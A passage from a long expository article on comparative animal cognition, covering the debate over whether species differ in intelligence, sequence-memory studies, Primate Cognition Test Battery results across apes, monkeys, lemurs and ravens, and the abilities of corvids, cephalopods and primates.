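Edmund Fantino thought the hypothesis was "almost inviolate in principle", since a defender can always blame a failure on some unexamined contextual variable. Kalat imagined aliens comparing an abacus with a computer. If they dismissed differences in speed, precision and input as merely sensory or motor, they would judge the two machines equal but learn little about what either can do. Herbert Roitblat added that asking only whether an animal can learn a task is a crude measure, because one species may need an hour of training and another a month. He accepted, though, that factors besides intelligence could explain the difference.

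Macphail had said that a consistent series of failures under systematic variation would change his mind, but he didn't think any proposed difference had enough failures to support it. Mauricio Papini suggested making such a series more convincing by checking whether the failures follow the evolutionary tree and whether effects that supposedly share a mechanism are all missing together. An unsuitable reward might explain one failure in goldfish, but it is a strained explanation for several related failures in goldfish, toads and turtles.

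Bitterman's results already suggested this. When the food stops altogether, rats trained with large rewards give up sooner than rats trained with small ones, but goldfish and painted turtles persist longer after large rewards. This is stronger evidence of a real difference than the missing slowdown alone, although it doesn't show what the difference is, and Bitterman allowed that it might not be in learning at all.

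### General learners or specialists?

Timothy Johnston objected that Macphail's definition of intelligence guaranteed his result. If only general abilities count as intelligence, a songbird's ability to learn songs can never count as a difference in intelligence. Johnston also interpreted the pigeons' maze results differently. The birds that matched the rats had received specially graduated training of up to 200 trials, with coloured cards to guide them. When Spetch and Edwards let pigeons fly between perches that held food, the birds needed no special training to perform as well as rats. To Johnston, this suggested that pigeons' memory for places is adapted to the way they normally feed.

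Macphail argues that only artificial tests can show whether an animal has abilities beyond its specialities, because watching it forage efficiently can't show whether it could solve a problem that never arises in the wild. Many species do learn artificial tasks, and it would be strange if a different speciality in each happened to produce the same ability as a by-product. He also checked an ecological explanation for why rats avoid places where they have just eaten. Some researchers thought they do this because food in the wild runs out there. If so, rats should behave differently with water, which they can reliably find in the same place, but they do equally well in radial mazes for water and for food.

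That is a good argument against one ecological hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out specialised learning in general. David Sherry argued that animals share basic forms of learning and that some also have restricted ones, such as song learning or the imprinting by which a young bird learns to recognise its parent. He also pointed out that human memory isn't a single process, since people with amnesia may lose one kind of memory and keep another. If general intelligence is also made up of several processes, two species could be equal in one and unequal in another.

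### How far does association go?

In *Sequences and animal intelligence*, Lind and Jon-And (2025) argue that associative learning explains much animal behaviour that looks like planning or reasoning. Like Macphail, they see one large gap between humans and other animals, but they trace it to memory for the exact order of events, which language requires. Unlike Macphail's, their account allows other animals to differ in how well they learn, because inherited tendencies can guide what each species learns.

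A reward at the end of a long routine doesn't obviously explain how an animal learns the early steps. The models that Lind and Jon-And describe explain this learning with two kinds of memory. One stores how well an action works in response to a stimulus, and the other stores how valuable the stimulus has become. A gull that has eaten from crisp bags comes to value the bags, so the sight of a bag rewards whatever the gull did to find it. Value spreads backwards from the food to earlier and earlier steps, and the gull never has to remember the order in which it saw things.

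Long routines are still hard to discover. An animal with *m* possible actions can combine them into *mˡ* sequences of length *l*. With ten actions, there are 1,000 three-step sequences and ten billion ten-step sequences. Young chimpanzees took nearly four years to combine the five actions needed to crack a nut with stones.

*Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* reports that chimpanzees' tool use has more structure than simple chains of actions can capture. Associative learning could still explain this. A chimpanzee can see from a nut already on the anvil what it has done so far, so the scene can guide its next step without any memory of the sequence.

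### Do other animals remember exact sequences?

The bolder claim is that animals remember a sequence of sights or sounds as a set of fading traces instead of a record of order. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017) proposed this in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, which collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals and found persistent errors, such as confusing a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red. After red and then green, the trace of green is stronger because it is more recent. That is often enough to tell two sequences apart, but it fails when they leave similar traces.

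In one experiment, zebra finches learned to respond to the sound sequences ABA and BAB and to ignore AAB, ABB, BAA and BBA. A person might notice that the correct sequences begin and end with the same sound. Finches that had learned this rule would have responded to ABBA, but these birds mostly ignored it. Its last three sounds are BBA, which they had learned to ignore. They did respond to ABAB, which breaks the rule but ends in BAB. Lind and Jon-And point out that both results are expected if the birds relied on fading memory traces of the sounds rather than a rule.

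Apes do no better on some of these tests. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023), bonobos did not learn to distinguish a blue–yellow sequence from the other three possible pairings, despite an average of 2,370 trials. The five people tested were mostly right after about 22 trials.

Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that tests using meaningless colours make animals look worse at remembering sequences than they are, an example of the old problem of contextual variables. They dropped two items, each a paper ball or a treat, into an upright tube one after the other. If paper went in first and a treat second, the paper held the treat in the tube. After any other sequence there was no treat to win from the tube, so the animal did better to point to a smaller reward outside.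 In one condition the experimenter tipped the treat out of the tube, so the result made physical sense, and in the other the treat came from a separate box.

People did better when the result made physical sense than when it was arbitrary. The animals provided much less information, because one chimpanzee passed the physical version after 324 trials, none finished the arbitrary version, and the monkeys mostly failed the training. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, replied that they would expect such difficulty. But the task also required self-control and working memory, so an animal could fail it without having a poor memory for order. Children found the arbitrary version difficult until the age of ten or eleven, which also complicates any claim that humans are born with a gift for sequences. Proponents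 of the sequence hypothesis accept that culture greatly improves human sequence skills.

Some animals may be exceptions. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* cites a report that Kanzi, a bonobo raised in a human environment, could distinguish "put oil in tomato" from "put tomato in oil". But *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?* found that two macaques and a language-trained bonobo learned to sort shapes but, unlike people, did not use a shape's position in a sequence to identify an ambiguous one.

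The trace account has more trouble explaining results from budgerigars. Spierings and ten Cate trained them to distinguish XYX sound patterns from XXY ones. Five of six birds then sorted patterns made of entirely new sounds, performing above chance from the first presentation. Lind and Jon-And discount this test because the birds received rewards for correct answers and could have learned during it, but such learning can't easily explain their success on the first presentation.

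Watanabe and Tsuji (2026), in *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task*, tried the same patterns with pictures. Two of their four budgerigars had not mastered the first stage after 10,068 and 17,194 trials. A third bird failed the next stage, and the fourth finished but did not apply the pattern to new pictures. Eight of ten students learned the pattern in an average of 28.5 trials and then made no mistakes with new pictures. Four birds are too few to be conclusive, but the contrast with the results for sounds suggests that the budgerigars' skill is tied to hearing, which they use to learn new calls throughout life. Macphail might have called the switch from sounds to pictures a change in a contextual variable. But if the skill exists only for sounds, Barton and Barrett's objection applies, because hearing is part of the ability.

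## How do species compare on the same tests?

Macphail and his critics were mostly arguing about experiments that different laboratories had run with different equipment, so an apparent difference between two species could have come from the procedures. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving several species the same long list of tasks. If species form a ladder, the same species should do better than the others on most of the tasks.

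The best-known set of tests of this kind is the Primate Cognition Test Battery. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports how young children, chimpanzees and orangutans did on it. Other teams have since given versions of it to monkeys, lemurs and birds.

### What the battery contains

The battery has 16 tasks grouped into six scales. Three physical scales test how an animal deals with objects, and three social scales test how it deals with others. One of the social scales is named after theory of mind, psychologists' term for understanding what others see, know and want.

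| Scale | A typical task | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Transposition: find food under one of three cups after the experimenter has swapped them around | 33% |
| Quantities | Relative numbers: choose the plate with more food | 50% |
| Causality | Noise: work out from shaken cups which one holds the food | 50% |
| Social learning | Get a reward out of a tube by the method a person has just shown | Unknown |
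| Communication | Comprehension: choose the cup that a person looks at, points to or marks | 50% |
| Theory of mind | Intentions: choose the cup that a person is trying and failing to open or reach | 50% |

Some trials of the noise task are harder because the experimenter shakes only the empty cup, and the animal has to infer from the silence that the food is in the other cup.

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks because the chance of guessing correctly differs. Chimpanzees were right on 70 percent of transposition trials, where guessing would yield 33 percent, and on 66 percent of relative-numbers trials, where guessing would yield 50 percent. On transposition they covered (70 − 33)/(100 − 33) = 55 percent of the gap between the guessing score and a perfect score, but on relative numbers they covered only (66 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 32 percent. Comparing two species on one task is safer,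 since guessing gives both the same expected score.

### Children and apes

Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. None had done the tasks before, and each spent three to five hours on them.

The researchers tested two accounts of what makes humans unusual. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, children should lead by about the same margin on physical and social tasks. The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, which then help them acquire everything else. In that case, children too young for school should lead mainly on social tasks. The average scores, in percent correct, fitted the cultural hypothesis.

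| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks is fragile because it comes from large differences that cancel out. Children did better on all three causality tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as the noise task, where they scored 85 percent to the chimpanzees' 61. Chimpanzees did far better at raking in food with a stick, with 74 percent succeeding compared with 23 percent of children. The raking task had only one trial but makes up a quarter of the causality average. Without it, children would lead on causality by 80 to 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that what sets humans apart might be a grasp of hidden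 causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

The children's social lead also depends partly on the social learning task, which has only three trials but supplies a third of the social average. Without it, their lead over chimpanzees falls from 39 points to 20, which is still a clear lead. The division into physical and social abilities is uncertain, since a later statistical reanalysis of the children's and chimpanzees' scores did not find that the tasks split that way, although it did find that the spatial tasks belonged together.

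Neither the children's capability profile nor the chimpanzees' dominates the other, because each group was clearly better at something. Chimpanzees dominate orangutans on the six scales but not on the 16 separate tasks, because orangutans scored two points higher on two of the tasks. Leads that small could easily be luck, so the evidence for ranking chimpanzees above orangutans on this battery is fairly good. The orangutans were younger on average, but several of the gaps remained when the researchers compared apes of similar ages.

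These results don't show that adult humans and chimpanzees are equally good at physical tasks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) point out in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* that the apes were mostly adults while the humans were toddlers, and that nobody had tested adult humans on the battery. Adult humans would presumably do best on almost all of it.

### Monkeys and lemurs

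Schmitt and colleagues gave the battery to 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons, with smaller equipment and twice as many trials in the choice tasks. On most scales the monkeys did about as well as the apes. Chimpanzees scored higher than macaques on the space scale and higher than both monkey species on the causality scale, but the causality gap came mainly from the raking task, which no monkey solved. Long-tailed macaques use stones to crack open shellfish in the wild, so failing to rake with a stick doesn't mean they can't use tools.

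Macaques even outscored the apes on the theory-of-mind tests. They followed the experimenter's gaze upwards on 57 percent of trials, compared with 22 percent for chimpanzees and 45 percent for the children in the earlier study. Schmitt and colleagues did not conclude that macaques understand minds better. Following a gaze may be little more than a reflex, and the macaques seemed especially alert to the person in front of them.

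Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, extended the comparison to lemurs, whose lineage split from that of monkeys and apes about 60 million years ago. They tested up to 15 grey mouse lemurs, 27 ring-tailed lemurs and 13 ruffed lemurs. Lemurs did worse than apes on the physical tasks overall, but the researchers found no significant difference among lemurs, monkeys and apes on the social tasks.

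Comparing these seven species can show whether scores rise with brain size, as some theories of general intelligence predict. The table below lists them from smallest brain to largest, with scores in percent. The causality scores exclude the raking task because most of the species could barely handle the stick. The theory-of-mind averages for mouse and ruffed lemurs seem to be swapped in the original lemur table, since the scores on individual tasks fit the opposite order. The table here switches them back.

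| Species | Brain volume (cc) | Space | Quantities | Causality | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey mouse lemur | 1.6 | 51 | 64 | 59 | 44 |
| Ring-tailed lemur | 22.9 | 44 | 59 | 64 | 57 |
| Ruffed lemur | 32.1 | 47 | 66 | 68 | 51 |
| Long-tailed macaque | 64 | 54 | 67 | 62 | 59 |
| Olive baboon | 167.4 | 69 | 66 | 61 | 57 |
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 71 | 68 | 63 | 40 |
| Orangutan | 377.4 | 60 | 63 | 61 | 36 |

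Among the seven species, the one with the larger brain did better on spatial tests in 17 of the 21 possible pairs. In the other four, mouse lemurs beat both larger lemur species, and chimpanzees and baboons beat orangutans. On theory of mind, the larger-brained species did better in only seven pairs, with one tie, and the two apes came last. Quantity scores hardly varied between species. A chimpanzee's brain is 230 times the size of a mouse lemur's, but chimpanzees scored only four points higher at choosing the larger amount of food. Ruffed lemurs had the best average on causality.

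Chimpanzees come close to ranking clearly above mouse lemurs. They scored higher on every scale except theory of mind, where the lemurs' advantage came entirely from the intentions task. In that task, lemurs chose the cup that a person was reaching for on 71 percent of trials, compared with 59 percent for chimpanzees. Fichtel and colleagues suspect that lemurs and monkeys just went to where they had seen a hand moving. That would explain the lemurs' success without any insight into intentions, but not why the chimpanzees made so little use of the same clue.

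### Ravens

Ravens are much more distantly related to apes than lemurs are. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), Pika, Sima and colleagues adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens, dropping the raking task. The birds answered by pointing or pecking with their beaks. The team tested them at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old, although one raven stopped taking part during the second round.

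The ravens did best on quantity tasks and worst on spatial tasks. They did about as well as the apes on quantities and theory of mind, slightly worse on causality and communication, and clearly worse on spatial tasks. The poor spatial results are surprising because ravens hide food and find it again, and other experiments have shown that they can keep track of hidden objects. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have treated the experimenter as a rival for the food. That is possible, but the study did not test it, and a rival should have distracted the ravens during the quantity tasks too.

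Four-month-old ravens did as well as sixteen-month-olds, which the researchers took as a sign of very rapid development. But one person ran most of the testing in the first two rounds and another in the last two, so the tester changed as the birds got older. The researchers allowed for this in their statistical analysis, but they also found that the tester's effect varied considerably between birds and between tasks. With so few ravens, the change of tester may have hidden some improvement with age.

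Other researchers gave the battery to four species of parrot, which are also reputed to be intelligent, and the parrots mostly did no better than guessing. If the scores directly measured intelligence, ravens would be near the apes and parrots far below the lemurs. Pika and colleagues note that the testers also differed. The people who tested the ravens had raised them by hand, while those who tested the parrots had not raised them, and some were strangers to the birds.

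### How a total can create a difference

Different ways of combining scores can give different answers even for two closely related species, as in the comparison of rhesus and Barbary macaques mentioned earlier. In *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025) used three social tasks of their own, rather than the Primate Cognition Test Battery, to test 60 rhesus macaques and 40 Barbary macaques.

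In the gaze task, a person looked up or down, and the researchers recorded whether the monkey looked up. In the knowledge task, a person watched a fruit roll into one box and then reached into either that box or the empty one. A monkey that expects people to act on what they have seen should look longer when the person reaches into the empty box. The monkeys did, looking for an average of 4.0 seconds, compared with 2.9 when the person reached into the box with the fruit. The goal task was similar. A person reached for one object and then, after the objects swapped places, reached for either the same object or the other one.

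The two species responded similarly in each task, yet 35 percent of the Barbary macaques passed all three, compared with 12 percent of the rhesus macaques. Much of that gap comes from multiplying three small differences, none of them convincing alone. Barbary macaques passed the three tasks at rates of 50, 77 and 66 percent, and rhesus macaques at 40, 63 and 59 percent. If the tasks were unrelated, we would expect 25 percent of Barbary macaques and 15 percent of rhesus macaques to pass all three. The researchers also counted any difference in the right direction as a pass, however small, so a monkey looking around at random would pass a looking-time task about half the time. When they instead combined each monkey's scores into a single summary measure, the species did not differ.

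Rhesus macaques were much bolder than Barbary macaques: 41 percent approached a strange toy, compared with 8 percent. But bolder monkeys did no better or worse on the social tasks.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Apart from apes doing better on spatial tests, nonhuman primates seem to have performed at about the same level, roughly as Macphail expected. But tests that are too crude to detect differences can also produce similar scores.

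A difference is statistically significant if it is too large to put down to chance. With few animals, even a big difference may not be significant. On the spatial tests, chimpanzees scored 71 percent, baboons 69 and orangutans 60. Fichtel and colleagues found a significant difference between chimpanzees and orangutans, but not between baboons and either of the other species. This doesn't mean that baboons equal both, since chimpanzees and orangutans would then have to equal each other. Baboons didn't differ significantly from either species because only five were tested, too few to say where baboons rank.

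In one communication task, an animal has to get the attention of a person who may be looking the wrong way. Baboons averaged 45 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −19 to 109 percent, which covers every possible score. To show that two species are about equal, researchers would have to decide which differences are too small to matter and then test enough animals to rule out larger ones, which none of these studies did.

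Some tasks are also so hard that nearly every animal fails, which hides any differences in ability. This is called a floor effect. No lemur or macaque solved the social learning task, and only one baboon solved it, and only once. A person demonstrated the solution, and the animals had to shake a tube or push a stick into it, which is awkward for a lemur. Fichtel and colleagues point out that ring-tailed and ruffed lemurs have learned from other lemurs in other experiments.

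An animal has little reason to concentrate on a test when guessing wins it food a third or half of the time. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, describe memory tests in which marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better with nine containers than with two, although nine should be harder. With nine, a random choice found food only 11 percent of the time, so the animals had more reason to concentrate. The battery mostly offers two or three choices, so it may underestimate several species, and not necessarily by the same amount.

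Despite these worries, the scores are at least partly repeatable. Schubiger and colleagues report that when researchers retested some chimpanzees after two years, their overall performance was fairly stable. That stability could still reflect a lasting trait other than intelligence, such as how much an ape trusts people.

### People, upbringing and familiar problems

A human gives the tests to every species, which could favor the children because only they are tested by a member of their own species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that this mattered. They add that the children were shyer than the apes in a separate temperament test, so unease is unlikely to explain the apes' low social scores.

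This reply is weaker for more distant species. Ring-tailed lemurs look where other lemurs look, but they did not reliably follow a person's gaze upwards in the battery. Ravens start to follow other ravens' gaze at about eight weeks old and humans' gaze seven weeks later. A raven tested with people between those ages would seem to lack an ability it already uses with other ravens.

Even apes can be sensitive to small changes in how a person tests them. In tests where a person indicates which container holds food, chimpanzees did better when the person reached out as if to grab the container than when the person pointed to help them. Perhaps competition makes more sense to them than help, but mistakes also had worse consequences in the competitive version, so the chimpanzees may have paid more attention.

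Upbringing affects performance on some tests. Chimpanzees that spent their first two years in poor conditions did worse on reversal learning as adults than the chimpanzees they were compared with, even after years together in the same facility. But on 13 tasks from the battery, chimpanzees raised by their mothers did about as well as those raised in a nursery. Researchers therefore have to check the effect of upbringing on each test rather than apply a standard correction.

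The choice of tasks may be the hardest problem to fix. Herrmann and colleagues based the battery on a theory of the problems primates face in the wild, but they chose the social tasks for their relevance to human culture. They acknowledge that a different battery could have given different results. Their choice suits a study of how children join a culture, but an overall ranking based on these tasks would face Barton and Barrett's objection to comparing species by abilities taken from the human mind.

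### Fairer tests

To deal with contextual variables, many researchers now aim for species-fair tests, which adapt a task to an animal's senses, body and motivation. For example, Schubiger and colleagues note that most male marmosets can't tell red from green, so researchers have tested marmosets with blue and yellow objects. Apes did better at getting food past a trap in a tube when they could rake the food towards themselves, which comes more naturally to them than pushing it away.

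When researchers adapt a task to each species, the species no longer take an identical test. Alessandroni, Altschul and colleagues describe a two-stage compromise in *Challenges and Promises of Big Team Comparative Cognition*. Researchers first give all the species a task that is as similar as possible, and then give each species a version that suits it. As with Bitterman's systematic variation, a gap that remains after the changes is more likely to reflect a difference in ability. The timing may also need to change, because a fish in an aquarium can wait 15 minutes between trials, but a monkey in a testing box can't reasonably do the same.

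How species compare on a test can depend on which species' way of life the test is modelled on. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish, some of which live nearby while others are passing through and will leave if they have to wait. In 2012, Salwiczek and colleagues turned this into a choice between two plates of food, one of which disappeared if the animal ate from the other first. Adult cleaner wrasse outperformed capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and orangutans. This counts against the nesting claim, which implies that apes can do whatever fish can do. It doesn't show that wrasse are more intelligent overall, just as the original battery doesn't show that lemurs are less so.

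### Larger samples

No single zoo or laboratory has enough animals of enough species to avoid small samples, so researchers have begun to pool their work. ManyPrimates, ManyBirds and ManyDogs each coordinate many sites, and a newer project, ManyManys, compares distantly related groups. Sites differ in equipment, food and the animals' past experience, which could obscure differences between species, so the teams record how each site ran its tests and include those details in the analysis. Alessandroni and colleagues argue that some variation between sites is also informative, because populations of one species may really behave differently.

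The ManyBirds project started by measuring fear of new things, which can distort almost any test. *Why some birds are more cautious than others*, from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, describes how the project tested 1,439 birds from 136 species. Researchers compared how long each bird took to touch familiar food with and without a strange object beside it. Species differed, partly according to their evolutionary history. A cautious bird may do badly on a puzzle because the apparatus is new, so measurements like these could help researchers separate caution from a lack of ability.

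*The evolution of primate short-term memory* (2022), by the ManyPrimates project, reports results for 421 primates from 41 species on the delayed-reaction test that Harlow had used. Apes remembered better than the monkeys of Africa and Asia, which did better than American monkeys and lemurs. The order is similar on the spatial memory task in the Primate Cognition Test Battery, where three lemur species scored 54 to 67 percent, two monkey species scored 68 and 83 percent, and two ape species scored 85 and 95 percent.

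This is better evidence for a ranking than Harlow had, though it ranks groups of primates on only one ability. It also counts against Macphail's plateau, unless the groups differ in motivation or attention in the same order. Close relatives had similar scores, and ancestry explained more of the variation than diet or social life did. The 41 species therefore provide far fewer than 41 independent tests. A single improvement in an ancestor of the apes could have raised the scores of every living ape.

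## What do corvids, octopuses and primates each do well?

A shared set of tests compares animals only on the abilities its designers picked. To find out what a species does best, researchers usually consider how it lives and design an experiment to test one ability. Such experiments have raised scientists' opinion of several animals, especially birds. But researchers tend to choose tasks the animal is likely to pass, and they rarely use the same procedure for two distantly related species.

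A profile of what corvids, the crow family, do well combines findings from different species. The best-known evidence on memory comes from scrub jays, on tool use from New Caledonian crows, and on planning from ravens. Nobody has shown that any one of these birds is equally good at all three.

### Corvids

Western scrub jays hide food and retrieve it later. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide peanuts and wax worms. The birds prefer the worms, but worms rot. Jays that had learned this searched for worms after four hours and for peanuts after five days. The experimenters had taken the food away and put in fresh sand, so smell could not have guided the birds. The jays seemed to know what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

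This doesn't necessarily mean that a jay recalls hiding the food the way a person recalls a past event. A jay may remember an old cache more weakly than a recent one, and it could learn that worms it remembers only weakly aren't worth digging up. Barton and Barrett use these birds as an example of a dispute that experiments have failed to settle, because a result that fits one explanation doesn't exclude the others. Researchers therefore call the jays' ability "episodic-like" memory. *Cognition without Cortex* (Güntürkün and Bugnyar, 2016) points out that chickens, pigeons and rodents have shown it too.

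Jays also seem to provide for the next morning. In a 2007 experiment, they learned that they would get breakfast in one room but not in another. When they were allowed to store pine nuts in the evening, they put most of the nuts in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, each room offered a different breakfast, and the jays tended to store in each room the food it usually lacked. In the first experiment, the jays may just have stored more food where they had been hungry, but hunger can't explain the second result. An inherited tendency to spread each food around might.

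Ravens guard their food caches differently against a rival that knows where the food is than against one that doesn't. They may also keep track of a large society. In *Why are ravens smart?*, Bugnyar (2023) describes a feeding site in the Austrian Alps where about 100 marked ravens, roughly half of those using the site, formed a clear dominance hierarchy. He infers that a raven can deal with the ranks of at least 200 others. He also raises a simpler possibility, that ravens judge rank on the spot from body size or displays.

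Wild New Caledonian crows use leaf stalks to get at beetle grubs. In the laboratory, they have solved problems that require several tools in sequence. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose stress in *Why birds are smart* (2024) that the crows kept track of tools and equipment they could not see at the time. This makes it less likely that the sight of each step simply prompted the next, as it may when chimpanzees crack nuts.

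In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested whether ravens can plan for events that never arise in the wild. Five ravens learned to open a box with a particular tool and to swap a token for food. Later the researchers let them choose from a set of items that included the tool or token and a small treat. The ravens usually chose the tool or token over the treat and used it when they got the chance, even the next day.

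Critics replied that the tool and the token had already earned the ravens food. Such objects become valuable in themselves, according to the account of learning that Lind and Jon-And apply to gulls and crisp bags. Lind simulated learners of this kind, and they chose much as the ravens did. In 2020, Markus Boeckle and colleagues published an experiment on New Caledonian crows that partly answers the objection. The crows saw one of several baited devices, chose among five objects five minutes later, and reached the device ten minutes after that. They picked the tool that fitted the device and ignored tools that had been useful elsewhere. A general liking for useful tools can't explain this, but a learned link between each device and its tool still could.

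Some corvid abilities have no obvious connection with storing food. In 2025 Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder reported that two carrion crows could pick out the odd shape among six on a screen, and did better when the other shapes were regular, such as squares. Baboons in an earlier study did not show this sensitivity to regularity. The result shows that some crows can do this, but two birds are too few to establish how well crows do in general.

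A profile should also include weaknesses, and Güntürkün and Bugnyar list several for corvids. Carrion crows lost track of food when experimenters swapped the containers around. Most corvids can work out where food is by seeing that one container is empty, but not by hearing that it is empty. Large-billed crows could judge how well they had done on a memory test, but not how well they were about to do.

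### Octopuses and cuttlefish

Octopuses, cuttlefish and squid are cephalopods, a group of molluscs. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, according to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, so any ability they share with birds or apes has had a long time to evolve separately.

Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016), in *Pull or Push?*, gave seven octopuses an L-shaped box with shrimp inside. One leg of the L stuck through a tight hole in a partition. Octopuses tend to pull hard on whatever they grab, but all seven learned to lever the box around its corner, as the task required. The researchers then made the partition opaque, turned the box upside down, and finally varied its position at random. Five of the seven succeeded on at least 80 percent of trials on the first day with the box upside down, and six did so on the first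 day with random positions.

Richter and colleagues argue that octopuses using trial and error would have performed equally well at every stage, whereas these octopuses slowed down after some of the changes. This is weak evidence because an animal that had learned one movement by trial and error would also slow down when that movement stopped working. A better sign of flexibility is that the octopuses did about equally well with all four random positions, two of which were new to them, but a habit of twisting the box until it comes loose would also work in every position.

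Temperament also affects such results. In *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance*, Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues (2023) found that octopuses that readily approached new objects were more likely to open a puzzle box, but didn't solve it faster than others.

When an octopus solves a puzzle, it is hard to tell how much its brain contributed and how much its arms did. About three-fifths of the animal's 500 million neurons are in its arms, and only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the arms, the optic lobes and the central brain, according to *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*. The brain seems to choose an action and send out a general command, while circuits in the arms control the details of the movement. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* notes that an arm separated from the brain can still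 reach, grip with its suckers and recoil.

In *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms*, Gendreau, Boucaud and colleagues (2025) filmed 14 octopuses feeling for hidden items inside an opaque dome. When a second arm joined one that had touched an item, it was an immediate neighbour 44 percent of the time, compared with the 29 percent expected if the octopus chose at random among its other seven arms. More distant arms often joined in when they happened to be near an opening. The films show flexible coordination, but they can't show how much of it the brain directed.

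Cuttlefish have passed a test of self-control. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), Schnell and colleagues let six cuttlefish choose between eating a piece of prawn at once and waiting for a live shrimp, which they preferred. All six learned to wait, and their maximum wait ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. Those that waited longest were also the quickest to learn which of two markers signalled food, and to adjust when the researchers switched the markers. With only six animals, one or two unusual individuals could produce this correlation, and two more cuttlefish had refused to take part.

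The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* compares cuttlefish's longest waits with those of chimpanzees. The researchers' explanation is that self-control may be a by-product of the long periods cuttlefish spend camouflaged and motionless to avoid predators. A cuttlefish might therefore wait well without the planning ability that people often associate with waiting.

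The comparison with chimpanzees depends heavily on the procedure. In an exchange task, an animal holds a piece of food and must give it back to get something better. In an accumulation task, food keeps arriving until the animal starts to eat. The table combines the cuttlefish results with waiting times that Güntürkün and Bugnyar collected.

| Animals | Task | Longest waits |
|---|---|---|
| Cuttlefish | Ignore prawn to get shrimp | 50 to 130 seconds |
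| Crows and ravens | Exchange for better food | 3 to 6 minutes |
| Crows and ravens | Exchange for more food | 20 seconds |
| African grey parrots | Accumulation | A few seconds |
| One African grey parrot | Obey the word "wait" to get better food | 15 minutes |
| Capuchins | Exchange for better food | 40 seconds |
| Macaques and chimpanzees | Exchange for more food | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Chimpanzees | Accumulation, with toys to play with | 18 minutes |

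Crows and ravens waited at least nine times as long for better food as for more food, a larger difference than many of those between species. African grey parrots could rank first or last depending on the task. Individuals also vary. In *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019) list finding the best measure of self-control as an unsolved problem.

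Cuttlefish also adjust to what they can expect to eat later. In *Cuttlefish show flexible and future-dependent foraging cognition*, they ate fewer crabs by day when shrimp, which they prefer, came every night, and they adjusted when the schedule changed. They may have been planning, or they may have been learning from past nights. In *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, five cuttlefish learned to choose a panel according to whether they had seen or smelt an item. All five still chose correctly with new items after three hours. They might have recalled the encounter, or settled on a panel at the start and remembered that choice.

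Very few studies have given cephalopods and vertebrates matched tests. Richter and colleagues explain that this is partly because octopuses break equipment, fight over it and lose interest in objects that yield no food, and because their arms are too flexible for tests such as the trap tube. Octopuses failed to learn a type of lever-pulling task that is routine for rats. The *NSF Workshop Report* suggests that experimenters may not yet be asking octopuses "the right questions", and adds that much of the older research was anecdotal. But if researchers blame every failure on the test, no result could ever count against the animal, as Fantino objected to Macphail.

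### Primates

Chimpanzees' nut cracking shows how long a primate may take to master a tool. Apes can also keep tools for later. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans took a suitable tool away and brought it back to use, in some cases after a night's sleep. The apes had already used the tool to get food, so the objection to the raven experiment applies here too. Researchers who accept only one of these results as evidence of planning need a reason other than the species.

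Primates may be strongest at working out what others know. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed films to about 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans while tracking their eyes. In one film, a man sees someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The man leaves, the figure slips away, and the man comes back. Most of the apes that looked at either haystack when he returned looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect to find the figure.

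The apes could have been following a rule that people search where they last saw something, without any idea of belief. Kano and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes had learned that they could see through it up close, while others had handled a similar barrier that was opaque. Both groups watched the same film, in which a man went behind the barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had handled the opaque barrier expected him to search in the wrong place. A simple rule about the man's movements would have led both groups to look at the same place, so the apes seem to have used their own experience to judge what he could see.

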